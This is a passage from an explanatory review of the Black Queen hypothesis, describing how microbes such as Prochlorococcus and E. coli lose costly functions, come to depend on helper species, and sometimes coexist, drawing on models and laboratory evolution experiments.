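These percentages describe how much of a mutant's need is met, not what share of the community are helpers. If a community made up entirely of helpers would leak four times as much as each cell needs, helpers could fall to about 25 percent of the community when B is 0.002, and to 20 percent when B is 0.2. If helpers alone would provide only 90 percent of a mutant's need, a mutant that saves 0.2 percent could never spread, but one that saves 20 percent could spread until helpers fell to 89 percent of the community.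 A function is therefore easier to lose when losing it saves more, and hard to lose at all when it barely leaks. *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities* reports a threshold of this kind in *E. coli*, where auxotrophs had an advantage only if their neighbours leaked enough amino acids or the experimenters added some.

The formula also shows why the function has to be vital. If a mutant can grow at half speed without any help, losing the function never slows its growth by more than 50 percent. With a saving of 60 percent, selection would favour losing the gene even after the last helper had gone, and the function would disappear from the community. A vital function persists because cells without it grow too slowly to eliminate the helpers.

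The straight-line relationship is the most doubtful assumption. Morris and colleagues expect the general conclusions to survive more complicated relationships, and they probably do, but the point at which gene loss stops could shift a lot. *Prochlorococcus* seems to tolerate peroxide up to a threshold and die rapidly above it. Calfee, Bowden and Zinser (2025), in *Rival phytoplankton contribute to the cross protection of Prochlorococcus from oxidative stress*, found that it grew normally below 100 nanomolar peroxide, while 350 nanomolar killed about 99 percent of the cells. With a response like that, losing the gene does almost no harm until helpers become too scarce to keep peroxide below the threshold, when it becomes lethal to most cells. Gene loss would therefore stop close to that point whether the benefit of losing the gene was 0.2 percent or 20 percent.

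### Two outcomes for the ancestor

The ancestor still performs the function and competes with the mutant for the same nutrient. Morris and colleagues describe two outcomes for it, which differ in who supplies the help.

In the first case, only the mutant and its ancestor are present. The mutant spreads until the remaining ancestors leak just enough for both to grow at the same rate. When mutants are rare, they increase because they get plenty of the leaked good without spending resources to make it. When ancestors are rare, they increase because they make their own while the mutants run short. The two therefore coexist, even in a well-stirred vessel with one supplied nutrient. The limit on the number of species still holds, since the leaked good limits the mutant just as the vitamin limited the efficient alga in Hutchinson's example.

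In the second outcome, unrelated organisms that do not compete with either of them already supply enough of the good. The mutant no longer reduces the supply as it spreads, so nothing limits its spread. The ancestor still spends resources on a function it does not need to perform, so it grows slightly more slowly than the mutant and dies out. The function remains in the community because the unrelated organisms still perform it.

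The formula for the stopping point implies that the ancestor disappears if outsiders alone supply more than a share 1 − B of the mutant's need, and persists if they supply less. Outside supply therefore removes the ancestor more readily when the function is a heavier burden. Suppose outsiders supply 90 percent. If the function burdens the cell heavily, with B at 0.2, the threshold is 80 percent and the ancestor goes extinct. If it burdens the cell lightly, with B at 0.002, the threshold is 99.8 percent, and enough ancestors survive to supply the remaining 9.8 percent.

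Losing a gene also does not separate the competitors' diets. By contrast, the acetate eater in Helling's chemostat gained a food that its rival left behind, which reduced the competition between them. Hesse and O'Brien (2024), in *Ecological dependencies and the illusion of cooperation in microbial communities*, point out that after a gene loss both parties still compete for the same limiting resource, and the beneficiary can now put more into getting it. Only the beneficiary's need for the helper keeps the helper from being outcompeted, and that need disappears when a third party provides the same help.

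*Prochlorococcus* appears to be a case of the second outcome, at least within its own genus. No sequenced strain has kept *katG*, and the usual candidate helpers are bacteria such as *Alteromonas*, which eat organic matter and do not compete with it for light. But Calfee and colleagues found that its competitors help too. They grew *Prochlorococcus* with *Synechococcus* and with two kinds of tiny algae, *Micromonas* and *Ostreococcus*, at densities typical of the open ocean. When they added peroxide in steps over one simulated day, more than 99.9 percent of *Prochlorococcus* cells died alone, compared with about 90 percent with *Synechococcus* or the algae and none with *Alteromonas*. Heat-killed cells gave no protection, so the living cells were probably breaking the peroxide down with enzymes.

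How much this matters at sea depends on which microbes are common there. Calfee and colleagues estimated each kind of cell's share of peroxide destruction by multiplying its rate per cell by its typical numbers. If every bacterium that eats organic matter destroyed peroxide as well as *Alteromonas*, these bacteria would account for about nine tenths of the total. If only a tenth of them did, the photosynthetic rivals would account for slightly more than half. If, in addition, only a tenth of the rivals carried the enzymes, the bacteria would again account for most of it. Some strains of *Synechococcus* lack catalase, so the loss may still be spreading through the community.

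McCullough and Talmy (2026), in *Resource competition modeling suggests hydrogen peroxide determines competitive outcomes among oligotrophic cyanobacteria*, modelled *Prochlorococcus* and *Synechococcus* competing for ammonium, using growth and peroxide rates mostly from laboratory measurements. Without peroxide, *Prochlorococcus* can maintain its numbers on about a quarter of the ammonium that *Synechococcus* requires, so it should win. Peroxide kills some *Prochlorococcus* cells, which raises the ammonium concentration it needs to maintain its numbers. At about 80 nanomolar of peroxide, the two organisms need the same concentration, and above that *Synechococcus* wins. Both the shift and the peroxide levels that cause it are within the range oceanographers measure in these waters.

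In the model, one competitor always excludes the other if no organism removes the peroxide, but both can persist under some conditions if *Synechococcus* removes it. When both persist, *Synechococcus* multiplies until it has lowered peroxide to the level at which the two are evenly matched, as in the first outcome. This takes more than a million *Synechococcus* cells per millilitre, but the sea seldom holds more than about 50,000. Coexistence at realistic numbers required about 100,000 *Alteromonas*-like bacteria per millilitre. When those bacteria were present and the peroxide supply was low, *Prochlorococcus* took over, as expected from Morris and colleagues' second outcome.

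The model keeps the bacteria at a fixed density and does not let them compete for ammonium, which places them outside the competition. In the real ocean, *Synechococcus* also survives because it uses nitrate better than *Prochlorococcus*, which mostly does not use it. The sister genera may therefore coexist for reasons that have little to do with help. *Microbial cross-feeding stabilized by segregation of a dependent mutant*, a laboratory study of a mutant and its ancestor, likewise attributes their persistence to living apart, although a different species supplied the good.

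### Shooting the moon

Morris and colleagues suggest, more tentatively than they argue the rest of their hypothesis, that a lineage that has become a helper for one function may become a helper for others as well. This resembles "shooting the moon" in Hearts, where a player who takes every scoring card, including the queen of spades, wins the hand instead of being penalised.

B grows with each loss because it is a proportion of the iron the cell still contains. Suppose an ancestral cell contains 100 units of iron and each of several functions requires 10. Losing the first function saves 10 percent. The cell then contains 90 units, so the second loss saves 11 percent, and the fifth saves 10 out of 60, or 17 percent. A helper that has kept all the functions would save only 10 percent by losing the same one.

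Because of the stopping rule, this difference keeps the helper lineage from losing the fifth function. The beneficiary lineage goes on losing it until helpers meet only 83 percent of its need, but a helper mutant without the function can spread only if helpers meet at least 90 percent. At 83 percent, such a mutant would lose more than it saves. The effect grows with each round, and eventually the community consists of many small, specialized beneficiaries and a few helpers with large genomes that perform a wide range of functions.

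The effect is too weak to matter much when each loss saves as little as losing catalase does. Ten losses that each save 0.2 percent would raise the saving from an eleventh from 0.2 to 0.204 percent, and ordinary differences between species would easily outweigh that increase. Shooting the moon is more plausible for a function such as nitrogen fixation than for peroxide removal.

Other differences may decide which organism becomes the helper. Hesse and O'Brien suggest that species with large populations or high mutation rates are more likely to become beneficiaries, because the right mutation appears in them sooner. The harm from lacking the function also matters. In one *E. coli* experiment they describe, the strain with less natural tolerance of an antibiotic kept the resistance enzyme in 15 of 18 populations. In the formula, that strain has a lower growth rate without the function, so losing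 it does more harm.

Being a helper has some advantages. Beneficiaries cannot eliminate a helper they need, which gives it what Morris and colleagues call "job security". Helpers may be few, but they should always be present, and they are keystone species because the community depends on them far more than their numbers would suggest. *Prochlorococcus* and *Pelagibacter* both lack catalase and together make up half or more of the microbes in some surface waters, so a minority must be keeping peroxide levels low for everyone else. *The pan-genome as a shared genomic resource* adds that a lineage with all its functions intact has an advantage after a population crash, when the neighbours that beneficiaries rely on may be gone. It also proposes a "strong" version of the hypothesis in which every lineage depends on others for some function, so no single species could colonize a new place by itself.

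Natural selection increases helpers' numbers when they become rare, but only if some are left. If a virus or a change in the weather kills the last few, the community loses the function, and the beneficiaries may then die too.

### Cheating and cooperation

Biologists who study social behaviour in microbes call a mutant a "cheater" if it stops contributing to something its group needs and gains at the group's expense. The usual example is *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium. Its cells gather into a mound, where a few turn into spores and most become non-reproducing support for them. Mutants that rarely take the supporting role leave more than their share of spores, and as these mutants multiply, the whole population makes fewer spores.

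A Black Queen beneficiary resembles a cheater, but Morris and colleagues argue that it harms the helper only if the same resource limits both of them. The word "cheater" might fit a new mutant spreading among its own ancestors, but it doesn't fit *Prochlorococcus*, which lives at a different level of the food chain from the bacteria that protect it. Those bacteria need organic carbon, much of which comes from *Prochlorococcus*. If losing a gene let *Prochlorococcus* grow faster, it may have supplied its helpers with more carbon, benefiting both.

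The photosynthetic rivals are in a worse position. *Synechococcus* uses scarce nutrients to make enzymes that destroy peroxide, and those enzymes then keep its most numerous competitor alive, which Calfee and colleagues call a twofold injury. Bacteria may harm it further. *Prochlorococcus Exudate Stimulates Heterotrophic Bacterial Competition with Rival Phytoplankton for Available Nitrogen* reports that substances from *Prochlorococcus* encourage bacteria that compete with its rivals. One beneficiary can thus repay one helper and harm another. Some later authors use separate terms for these cases. The segregation study reserves "beneficiary" for mutants that do not harm the producer and calls the rest cheaters, so *Prochlorococcus* would be both.

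A second dispute is over whether the helpers are cooperating. Microbiologists often describe a community as cooperative when one species helps another to grow. Hesse and O'Brien object that the standard definition also requires selection to favour the helpful trait at least partly because it benefits the recipient. Elephant dung feeds dung beetles, but elephants did not evolve to produce dung for beetles. Similarly, *Alteromonas* removes peroxide because peroxide is dangerous to it, and it would do so even if *Prochlorococcus* did not exist.

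Help that reduces the helper's own reproduction is hard to explain, because a cell that gave none would do better. The usual explanations are that the helper gets something back or that the recipients are relatives that carry the same genes. Hamilton's rule, which formalises the second explanation, says that selection favours the help when the recipient's gain in reproduction, multiplied by their relatedness, exceeds the helper's loss. Unrelated microbes in open water would seldom satisfy the rule. The Black Queen hypothesis needs neither explanation, because the helper performs the function for its own benefit. The hypothesis instead explains why the beneficiary stopped performing it.

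By the same reasoning, beneficiaries are not guaranteed continued help. If selection maintains the function only because it benefits the helper, a helper that gained access to a less burdensome source of the product would lose the function as readily as any other organism, however many others relied on it.

Some goods are both cooperative and Black Queen functions. A bacterium that secretes siderophores to capture iron mostly helps its close relatives, and selection may favour the secretion for that reason. When an unrelated species uses the same siderophores, that benefit is accidental. Hesse and O'Brien therefore accept that Black Queen functions can include cooperative ones, as long as researchers don't infer cooperation from dependence.

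Sachs and Hollowell (2012) were more hopeful in *The Origins of Cooperative Bacterial Communities*, a commentary on the original paper. They argued that one-sided dependence can favour the spread of closer partnerships in which neither side can live alone, and that bacterial communities might often contain them. Hesse and O'Brien agree that this can happen and describe how. One species loses a function that the other leaks, and the second then loses a different function that the first leaks, so each depends on the other. At this stage both are only leaking. The relationship becomes cooperative only when each releases more than its own needs require. Selection favours the surplus because a better-fed partner returns more of what the giver lacks.

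The two positions differ mainly over how often the third step happens, and there is little evidence either way. Sachs and Hollowell expected cooperating partners to have lost complementary functions from their genomes. This pattern would show that each partner needs the other, but both the second and third steps produce it. To detect the third step, a biologist would have to compare how much each partner releases with the amount released by a strain of the same species that has never had a partner. For microbes taken from the wild, that strain is usually unavailable.

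## Do such dependencies really evolve, and do they deepen?

Biologists can seldom find a wild strain that has never had a partner, but in the laboratory they can freeze a sample of one, let its descendants evolve for months or years, and then thaw the sample and grow it alongside them. Such experiments test whether cells gain by losing a function, as the Black Queen hypothesis holds, and whether the resulting dependence then deepens. The results mostly agree when the growth medium contains the lost product, but often conflict when the product has to come from neighbouring cells.

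### When the medium supplies the product

The simplest test is to delete a gene and add the missing product to the medium. In *Experimental Evolution of Metabolic Dependency in Bacteria*, D'Souza and Kost (2016) cite several earlier studies of this kind, in which engineered auxotrophs could outgrow their unmodified parents if the medium contained enough of what they lacked. Because researchers built these mutants, the studies do not show that such mutants arise and spread unaided.

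Koskiniemi, Sun and colleagues (2012), in *Selection-Driven Gene Loss in Bacteria*, examined spontaneous deletions in *Salmonella enterica*. About a quarter raised the cell's fitness, meaning how fast it multiplies relative to a competitor, under at least one set of growth conditions. The team then grew normal bacteria in rich medium for 1,000 generations. Some deletions took over, and recreating them in the original strain raised its fitness substantially. This is good evidence that selection can remove genes a cell does not need, though a cell can lose many such genes without becoming dependent on anything.

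D'Souza and Kost looked directly for dependence. They started 16 populations of *E. coli* from a prototrophic strain and grew eight in a medium with all 20 amino acids and eight in the same medium without any. Every day they moved 1,000 cells from each population to fresh medium, and at intervals they tested 1,000 colonies per population for auxotrophs.

No auxotrophs were found in the populations with amino acids up to generation 500. By generation 2,000, six of those eight populations contained some. The average auxotroph could no longer make ten of the amino acids, and a few strains needed all 20. Several of the mutations damaged genes that regulate many others, which may be how a single strain came to need so many amino acids. Only one of the sequenced strains had lost genes for making an amino acid.

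The auxotrophs remained a small minority, at 0.6 to 7.5 percent of the cells in the populations where they appeared. Their share also fluctuated, falling in one population from 5.7 percent at generation 1,500 to an undetectable level 500 generations later.

Mutation without selection could also explain the auxotrophs that D'Souza and Kost found, although they argued that the mutants would hardly have become common enough to detect unless selection favoured them. If random mutation disables any given gene once in ten million cell divisions, and a cell needs about a hundred genes to make the 20 amino acids, about 2 percent of cells would become auxotrophs within 2,000 generations even if losing those genes made no difference to growth. That is similar to what the team found.

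Their competition experiments are better evidence. The 28 evolved auxotrophs they tested beat the ancestor in medium with amino acids and lost to it in medium without them. Because each strain had picked up other mutations too, the team also put individual mutations into the ancestor. Of seven that caused auxotrophy, four significantly raised fitness in the medium with amino acids. Selection therefore probably favoured some of the losses, while others may have spread by chance or alongside a useful mutation. It is unclear why the auxotrophs had an advantage. They may have saved the resources that go into making enzymes, or burned some of the supplied amino acids as fuel.

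### When neighbours supply the product

Three of the eight populations grown without amino acids also produced auxotrophs, which made up about 1 to 2 percent of the cells. Each strain needed only one or two amino acids. They could not have grown on the medium alone, so they presumably used amino acids released by the prototrophs around them.

D'Souza and Kost grew evolved auxotrophs in medium without amino acids. The auxotrophs did not grow alone, but with prototrophs from their own population they multiplied about as well as they did alone with amino acids. Auxotrophs that had evolved in the rich medium grew less well with the ancestral strain than with the prototrophs they had evolved alongside, so either they had become better at capturing amino acids or the prototrophs had begun to release more.

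*Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities* reports a less favourable result. Ramesh and her co-workers tested what happens to an auxotroph when it first appears among normal ("wild-type") cells. They loaded *E. coli* into chambers 40 micrometres wide and 0.8 micrometres deep, where they could follow every cell under a microscope. About one cell in ten was an auxotroph that could not make methionine, proline or tryptophan. Fresh glucose medium flowed past the chambers.

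Without added amino acids, the wild-type cells grew at 0.70 per hour and the auxotrophs at 0.23, so the ratio of auxotrophs to wild-type cells halves every hour and a half. When the team added the missing amino acid, the auxotrophs grew at 0.90 per hour and the wild type at 0.84, so the ratio would double about every 12 hours. The auxotrophs therefore do grow faster by not making the amino acid when it is supplied. The team fitted a model to these measurements and estimated that the wild-type cells would have to leak about 25 times more amino acid before auxotrophs could outgrow them on leakage alone.

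Auxotrophs also slowed one another's growth. A cell's offspring tend to stay next to it, so a successful auxotroph soon has auxotrophic neighbours that take up the same scarce amino acid. For every 10 percent increase in the share of auxotrophs within 5 micrometres, an auxotroph's growth fell by 7 to 12 percent, depending on the amino acid. Wild-type cells near auxotrophs also grew slightly more slowly, probably because they normally take back some of what they leak.

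The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. In both, auxotrophs outgrew the original strain when the medium contained the nutrients they needed and fell behind when it lacked them. The difference is that D'Souza and Kost's evolved auxotrophs could persist in small numbers on what prototrophs released, and could increase when rare among the prototrophs they had evolved with.

Several differences in method might explain this. D'Souza and Kost's bacteria used up their food each day, and starving or bursting cells release much of their contents. In the chambers, cells grew steadily on a constant flow of food, and Ramesh's team lists the lack of starvation and cell death as a limitation. The strains Ramesh's team used had also not been grown together before, whereas D'Souza and Kost's had shared a vessel for up to 2,000 generations. Neither experiment separates these possible causes.

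If leakage from healthy neighbours is usually as low as in the chambers, auxotrophs in nature must have richer sources. Ramesh's team points to the gut, where the host supplies nutrients, to soil and water, where decaying matter does, and to the sea, where viruses burst large numbers of bacteria. This would help explain why auxotrophs are so common in genome surveys. A genome shows at most that a cell needs a substance from outside, not whether a living neighbour, a dead one or a host provides it. Only a living neighbour's supply creates a lasting relationship between two competitors.

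### Switching a gene off instead of losing it

A bacterium may not lose genes even when a neighbouring species supplies a nutrient it needs. In *Reciprocal cross-feeding between bacteria can limit the emergence of metabolic dependencies*, Chuang, Behringer and colleagues (2026) paired *E. coli* with *Rhodopseudomonas palustris*, a photosynthetic bacterium that turns nitrogen gas into ammonium. The *R. palustris* strain was engineered to release ammonium, which *E. coli* needed, and *E. coli* fermented glucose into acids that fed *R. palustris*. They followed ten cocultures (vessels containing both species) and ten cultures of each species alone for between 650 and 803 generations.

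*R. palustris* also releases adenine, one of the building blocks of DNA. Making adenine uses a lot of energy, so the team expected *E. coli* in the cocultures to lose the genes for it. But none of the 40 coculture isolates they tested needed adenine, and sequencing found no mutations in the relevant genes. Among 40 isolates of *E. coli* that had evolved alone, however, ten could not grow in a minimal medium, and adding adenine restored growth in four of them. The team does not know why isolates that needed adenine appeared where no partner was supplying it, though *E. coli* subpopulations may have been feeding one another.

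Chuang and colleagues propose that gene repression explains the coculture results. Bacteria can switch a gene off, or nearly off, when its product is already available, and most of a gene's burden on a cell comes from using it. The team measured the activity of *purH*, one of the adenine-making genes, by the amount of messenger RNA copied from it. In cocultures, its activity was 20 percent of the level in *E. coli* growing alone. Adding adenine to *E. coli* growing alone reduced its activity to 12 percent, so adenine probably caused the drop in the cocultures.

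If a cell can turn a gene down, a supply from neighbours that makes the gene unnecessary also reduces the benefit of losing it. Suppose a pathway at full activity slows a cell's growth by 5 percent. A cell that cannot regulate the pathway would gain that 5 percent by losing it. If a supply from neighbours already cuts the pathway's activity to a fifth, and the burden falls in proportion, losing it gains only 1 percent. Under the stopping rule in Morris and colleagues' model, neighbours would then have to meet 99 percent of the mutant's need, instead of 95 percent, before the loss became advantageous.

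Chuang and colleagues tested this directly by deleting *purH*. The mutant grew no faster than its parent when adenine was present. When they mixed the two strains with *R. palustris*, the mutant did not increase relative to its parent, although those measurements were noisy. This test matters more than the failure to find auxotrophs among 40 isolates, because a sample that small could easily miss rare ones. If 2 percent of the *E. coli* in every coculture had been auxotrophs, similar to the frequencies in D'Souza and Kost's populations, the sample would have had a 45 percent chance of containing none.

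Iron gave a similar result. *R. palustris* growing alone often evolved mutants that had stopped making iron-capturing siderophores and probably used those made by other cells. Few such mutations appeared in the cocultures, where a siderophore gene was a fifth as active as in *R. palustris* alone. *E. coli* made iron easier to obtain there, perhaps because *R. palustris* could use *E. coli*'s siderophores.

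Wild-type cells also turn down their amino-acid genes when the medium supplies the product, but not always completely. Ramesh's auxotrophs outgrew the wild type by 7 percent, which her team attributes to the remaining activity of those genes in the wild type. How much a cell gains by losing a gene thus depends on how tightly it regulates that gene, which may be why amino acids and adenine gave different results.

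A cell that has only switched a gene off can switch it back on when its neighbour disappears, but a cell that has lost the gene cannot. Two species that only switch genes off could therefore exchange a substance for a very long time without either coming to need it.

Some of the *E. coli* populations did adapt to the adenine. In the cocultures, they evolved up to 40 copies of a stretch of DNA that includes the gene for an adenine transporter, and several isolates grew better with adenine than without it. Making more of the transporter did not by itself help the ancestor, so the benefit may require other genes in that stretch. These cells had probably become better at using a neighbour's adenine while keeping the ability to make their own.

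Chuang and colleagues also cite their earlier work on nitrogen fixation, which uses a lot of energy and seems to be one of the functions that best fit the Black Queen hypothesis. Bacteria that relied on a neighbour's ammonium grew more slowly than they did on nitrogen gas, even when the neighbour was a strain engineered to release ammonium. Leakage was again too low, so a mutant that had lost nitrogen fixation would have had no advantage.

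### Dependence without an advantage

If selection does not always favour losing a function, other processes, such as genetic drift, may explain some of the dependence in nature. D'Souza and Kost cite experiments in which bacteria ended up with much smaller genomes after researchers repeatedly reduced their populations to a single cell.

Large populations can also lose genes without selection for the loss, as long as the loss does no harm. The biologist Arlin Stoltzfus proposed the general idea, constructive neutral evolution, in 1999. Suppose a cell makes an amino acid that its surroundings also happen to supply. The cell doesn't need the supply at first. But a mutation that stops it from making the amino acid, which would once have killed it, is now harmless and can spread by chance. Once the mutation has spread, the population needs the supply. W. Ford Doolittle and T. D. P. Brunet applied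 this idea to microbial communities and called it the Gray Queen hypothesis.

Regaining a lost function would require a mutation that repairs the exact damage, whereas many different mutations can cause further damage. Dependence therefore tends to increase even if it never benefits any of the organisms. Supporters of this explanation argue that biologists should treat it as the default, and accept an adaptive one only after showing that the change was an advantage.

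When the medium supplies the product, the mutant should beat its ancestor under the Black Queen hypothesis and tie with it under the Gray Queen hypothesis. Some of the mutations that D'Souza and Kost reconstructed were advantageous and others were neutral. The two processes also take different amounts of time. If one division in ten million disables a given gene, neutral loss of that gene would take on the order of ten million generations to become typical of a population. With an advantage as large as that of Ramesh's auxotrophs, a mutant would go from one cell in a billion to half the population in a little over 400 generations. Neutral loss is too slow to transform a laboratory population, but ten million generations of a bacterium that divides once a day take only about 27,000 years, which is short in the history of most lineages. Living species with missing genes may therefore have lost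 them either way.

Such mutations may also spread because the supplied substance is harmful. In earlier cocultures, Chuang's group had used MG1655, a common laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and a few cells evolved mutations in the adenine-making genes. MG1655 carries an old mutation that makes adenine slow its growth, and either deleting *purH* or repairing the old mutation removed the harm. The strain in the newer experiment already had the repair, and it evolved no such losses. The earlier mutants probably spread because they were protected from adenine's harm. Saving the resources that go into making adenine, the benefit proposed by the Black Queen hypothesis, may have had nothing to do with it.

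Bacteria also acquire genes from one another (horizontal gene transfer), which can make dependence more or less likely. Goyal (2022), in *Horizontal gene transfer drives the evolution of dependencies in bacteria*, reconstructed gene gains and losses across a family tree of 835 bacterial species. He concluded that the genes a lineage gains can affect which genes it later loses. For example, a lineage that acquires a new way of taking up an amino acid might later lose the ability to make it. In that case, researchers who look only for missing genes would overlook the earlier gain.

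Takeuchi, Fullmer and colleagues (2024), in *The Constructive Black Queen hypothesis*, point out that a cell can stop making a shared product in several ways. It can delete the gene, which saves the most resources. It can also silence the gene, or go on making a protein that no longer works, which saves nothing and is therefore neutral. In the last two cases a damaged copy of the gene remains in the genome, where further mutations may give it a new use.

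In one simulation, cells shared a product with their neighbours, and each gene was a string of four digits that mutation could change into a useful new gene. The new gene usually took over the population sooner when cells could live on their neighbours' product than when they had to rely on spare copies made by gene duplication. If making the shared product was a heavy burden on cells, however, sharing slowed the new gene's spread.

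In these simulations, the average age of dependent lineages levelled off at about 3,000 generations because new non-producers kept arising from producers and replacing older ones. The newcomers had an advantage because they started out next to a producer. A population can therefore always contain dependent cells even though no single dependent lineage survives for long. The auxotrophs that came and went in D'Souza and Kost's cultures may have been an example. Such turnover would leave little time for any one lineage to become more dependent.

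### Does exchange deepen once it exists?

To study what happens next, researchers usually start with two strains that already need each other. Luo and colleagues describe an experiment in which Harcombe grew *Salmonella enterica* with a strain of *E. coli* that could not make methionine. The *E. coli* ate lactose, and the *Salmonella* lived on its waste. The *Salmonella* evolved to release about 15 times as much methionine as its wild type. Releasing methionine uses resources, but the extra methionine led the *E. coli* to produce more waste for the *Salmonella* to eat.

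In a later experiment with the same two species, *E. coli* evolved to secrete galactose, a sugar it could have eaten itself. The mutation made the strain grow more slowly on its own. It could spread because the cells did not mix freely, so the *E. coli* that released galactose got most of the extra methionine from the *Salmonella* they had fed. Hesse and O'Brien's last step towards cooperation, in which one species releases a surplus and its partner gives something in return, has therefore occurred in the laboratory.

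Other pairs became less suited to living alone. Luo and colleagues cite two *E. coli* auxotrophs that, after evolving together, made much more of the amino acids they exchanged. The evolved strains grew worse than their ancestors when researchers grew them separately and supplied what each lacked, because they still spent resources on overproduction with no benefit in return.

None of these strains had come to need anything new from its partner. Scarinci, Ariens and colleagues (2024) looked for new dependence of this kind in *Enhanced metabolic entanglement emerges during the evolution of an interkingdom microbial community*. They paired *E. coli* that could not make histidine with baker's yeast that could not make arginine, and each supplied what the other lacked. The team moved a tenth of the culture to fresh medium at each transfer. After about 50 generations, the pair reached its maximum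 growth rate much sooner than at the start. The team continued some lines for 269 generations.

The first change occurred within seven generations in every line, when *E. coli* lost *argR*, a regulatory gene that had limited how much arginine it made and how much histidine it took up. Losing the gene slowed the growth of *E. coli* when it had all the histidine it needed, but the extra arginine helped the yeast. Selection probably favoured the loss because it let cells capture more histidine. One mutation changed both traits (pleiotropy), so *E. coli* became a better partner without selection having to reward the help it gave.

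Every yeast line then evolved a broken *gdh1*, the gene for its main enzyme for using ammonium, and most later broke a second ammonium gene. This was surprising because the medium always contained plenty of ammonium. The yeast had begun to use arginine, which only the bacteria provided, as its main source of nitrogen. The change may have helped the yeast compete for arginine, although the team could not establish why selection favoured it.

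The order of the changes mattered. When the team introduced the *gdh1* loss into yeast living with the original *E. coli*, the community grew poorly or not at all. The yeast could do without ammonium only after the bacteria had begun to release more arginine. This supports the idea that dependence can deepen step by step, with one partner's change making the other's possible.

To test how far the dependence had deepened, the team restored the yeast's arginine gene. The restored yeast could live alone, but it grew poorly on ammonium and did better with *E. coli* present. *E. coli* with its histidine gene restored gained no more from the yeast than its ancestor with the same gene restored. The added dependence was therefore partial and limited to the yeast. Yeast that evolved in a medium containing both amino acids showed hardly any added dependence, and in such a medium the evolved strains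 of both species lost to their ancestors.

Theorists often suppose that help between partners evolves when cells live in groups, because groups of good partners outgrow other groups. Scarinci and colleagues tested this by repeating the experiment with *E. coli* that stick to yeast and form clumps. The same mutations appeared in much the same order, so grouping was not necessary here.

### How exchange comes apart

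Scarinci and colleagues started with several pairs of auxotrophs, but most either collapsed during the first 10 to 15 transfers or ended when one partner regained the ability it lacked. Only the histidine and arginine pair lasted. The well-known cases of deepening come from pairs that survived long enough to study, so they probably make deepening look more common than it is.

Exchange often weakens when the environment makes it unnecessary. Luo and colleagues cite an experiment in which cross-feeding strains evolved in a nutrient-rich medium. Selection worked against releasing the exchanged substances, and the strains grew less well when researchers moved them back to a poor medium. Environments that already contain amino acids, where auxotrophs evolve most readily, are therefore poor places for them to form partnerships.

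Partnerships can also fail because the partners adapt at different speeds. In one pair of *E. coli* auxotrophs, the strain that needed lysine could adjust how it used lysine when supplies changed, but the strain that needed arginine could not adjust in this way. The first strain outcompeted the second, and the pair collapsed because neither could live without the other.

Even well-matched partners may adapt slowly to a new threat. When researchers exposed *E. coli* and *Salmonella* to antibiotics, resistance evolved more slowly in pairs that needed each other than in either species growing alone. In a mathematical model, reliance on a partner was enough by itself to slow the evolution of resistance. A resistant cell gains little if the partner that feeds it is still sensitive to the drug. In another antibiotic experiment, pairs of amino-acid auxotrophs grew worse or died out, while self-sufficient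 strains were generally better able to adapt.

Finally, a dependent strain can recover its independence. Researchers grew *E. coli* auxotrophs for methionine and isoleucine together under salt stress or with a toxic chemical, *p*-nitrophenol. In both cases one strain evolved a way to bypass its missing step, and it alone survived. In a different experiment, two specialists broke down naphthalene, a pollutant, by each doing part of the process. The researchers alternated naphthalene with pyruvate, a food the two strains competed for, and a self-sufficient strain appeared that had probably regained its missing genes by gene transfer. It grew faster and produced more cells on naphthalene than the two specialists together, and it came to dominate the community.

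## When does dependence stop competitors from excluding one another?

While naphthalene was the only food, neither of the two specialists that broke it down could have displaced the other, because each performed a step the other could not. A strain that performed every step displaced both. Dependence therefore protects an organism from some competitors but not others.

### Who is protected from whom

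A beneficiary that competes for food with its only helper cannot eliminate that helper, because the beneficiary grows more slowly as helpers become scarce. But the helper needs nothing from the beneficiary, and will eliminate it if the helper grows faster even when the leaked good is plentiful.

This argument holds only if helpers keep enough of their own product to grow when surrounded by beneficiaries. If too much leaks away, the beneficiaries eliminate the helpers and then starve. Helpers also lose their protection when another organism supplies the same product. *Less Is More*, a review of genome reduction in bacteria, describes such outside suppliers as very likely in natural communities.

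Mutual dependence is more symmetrical, because either partner would starve if it eliminated the other. *Beyond 16S rRNA Community Profiling*, a review of diversity within gut species, extends this to whole communities. It argues that if many members lost functions that others supply, the resulting network of dependencies would prevent any of them from outcompeting the rest. It adds that there was little evidence of such networks at the time, because they are hard to detect from genomes alone.

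Even a complete network would protect its members only from one another, so an outsider that needs none of them could still displace them all. The network also protects a role rather than the lineage that fills it, so a mutant that supplies the same substance and grows faster than its parent strain can replace the parent without harming the other partner.

| Relationship | Protected by dependence | Not protected by dependence |
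|---|---|---|
| A beneficiary and its only helper | The helper, from the beneficiary | The beneficiary, from the helper |
| A beneficiary and one of several suppliers | Neither | Both |
| Two partners that need each other | Each, from the other | Both, from an outsider that needs neither |
| Two rivals that need the same partner | The partner, from both rivals | Each rival, from the other |

Partners that cannot exclude each other because they depend on each other can still collapse together. An organism without this protection may survive for other reasons, such as eating a different food from its competitors.

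### A helper and its mutant on one food

Morris, Papoulis and Lenski (2014), in *Coexistence of evolving bacteria stabilized by a shared Black Queen function*, tested whether a helper and a beneficiary can coexist when they are nearly identical and compete for a single resource. They started with a strain of *E. coli* sensitive to hydrogen peroxide and gave it a plasmid (a small ring of DNA separate from the chromosome) carrying the gene for KatG, the peroxide-destroying enzyme that *Prochlorococcus* lacks. Cells sometimes lose a plasmid when they divide, so plasmid-free cells arose that no longer used resources to make the enzyme.

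Without peroxide, the plasmid-free cells outcompeted the others. With peroxide, the two types coexisted for at least 1,200 generations in all three populations that the team followed.

The survival of the helpers, the plasmid carriers, is more informative than that of the plasmid-free cells. Plasmid-free cells might have persisted merely because the carriers kept producing them. Nothing similar replenished the carriers, which lost the competition whenever peroxide was absent. The carriers most likely survived because the plasmid-free cells depended on them.

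The proportions of plasmid carriers and plasmid-free cells fluctuated as useful mutations arose in one type or the other, but both types persisted. The carriers evolved so that the plasmid slowed their growth less, and they also removed peroxide faster than their ancestor had. The plasmid-free cells still depended on them at the end. Three populations are a small sample, but the test was strict because the two types had only one food to compete for.

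### When one partner no longer needs the other

Researchers can make a two-way dependence one-sided by adding one of the exchanged nutrients to the medium. The species that needed the nutrient can then live alone, while its partner still cannot. Earlier studies suggested that both species persist if the independent one grows more slowly, but that the partner disappears if the independent one grows faster.

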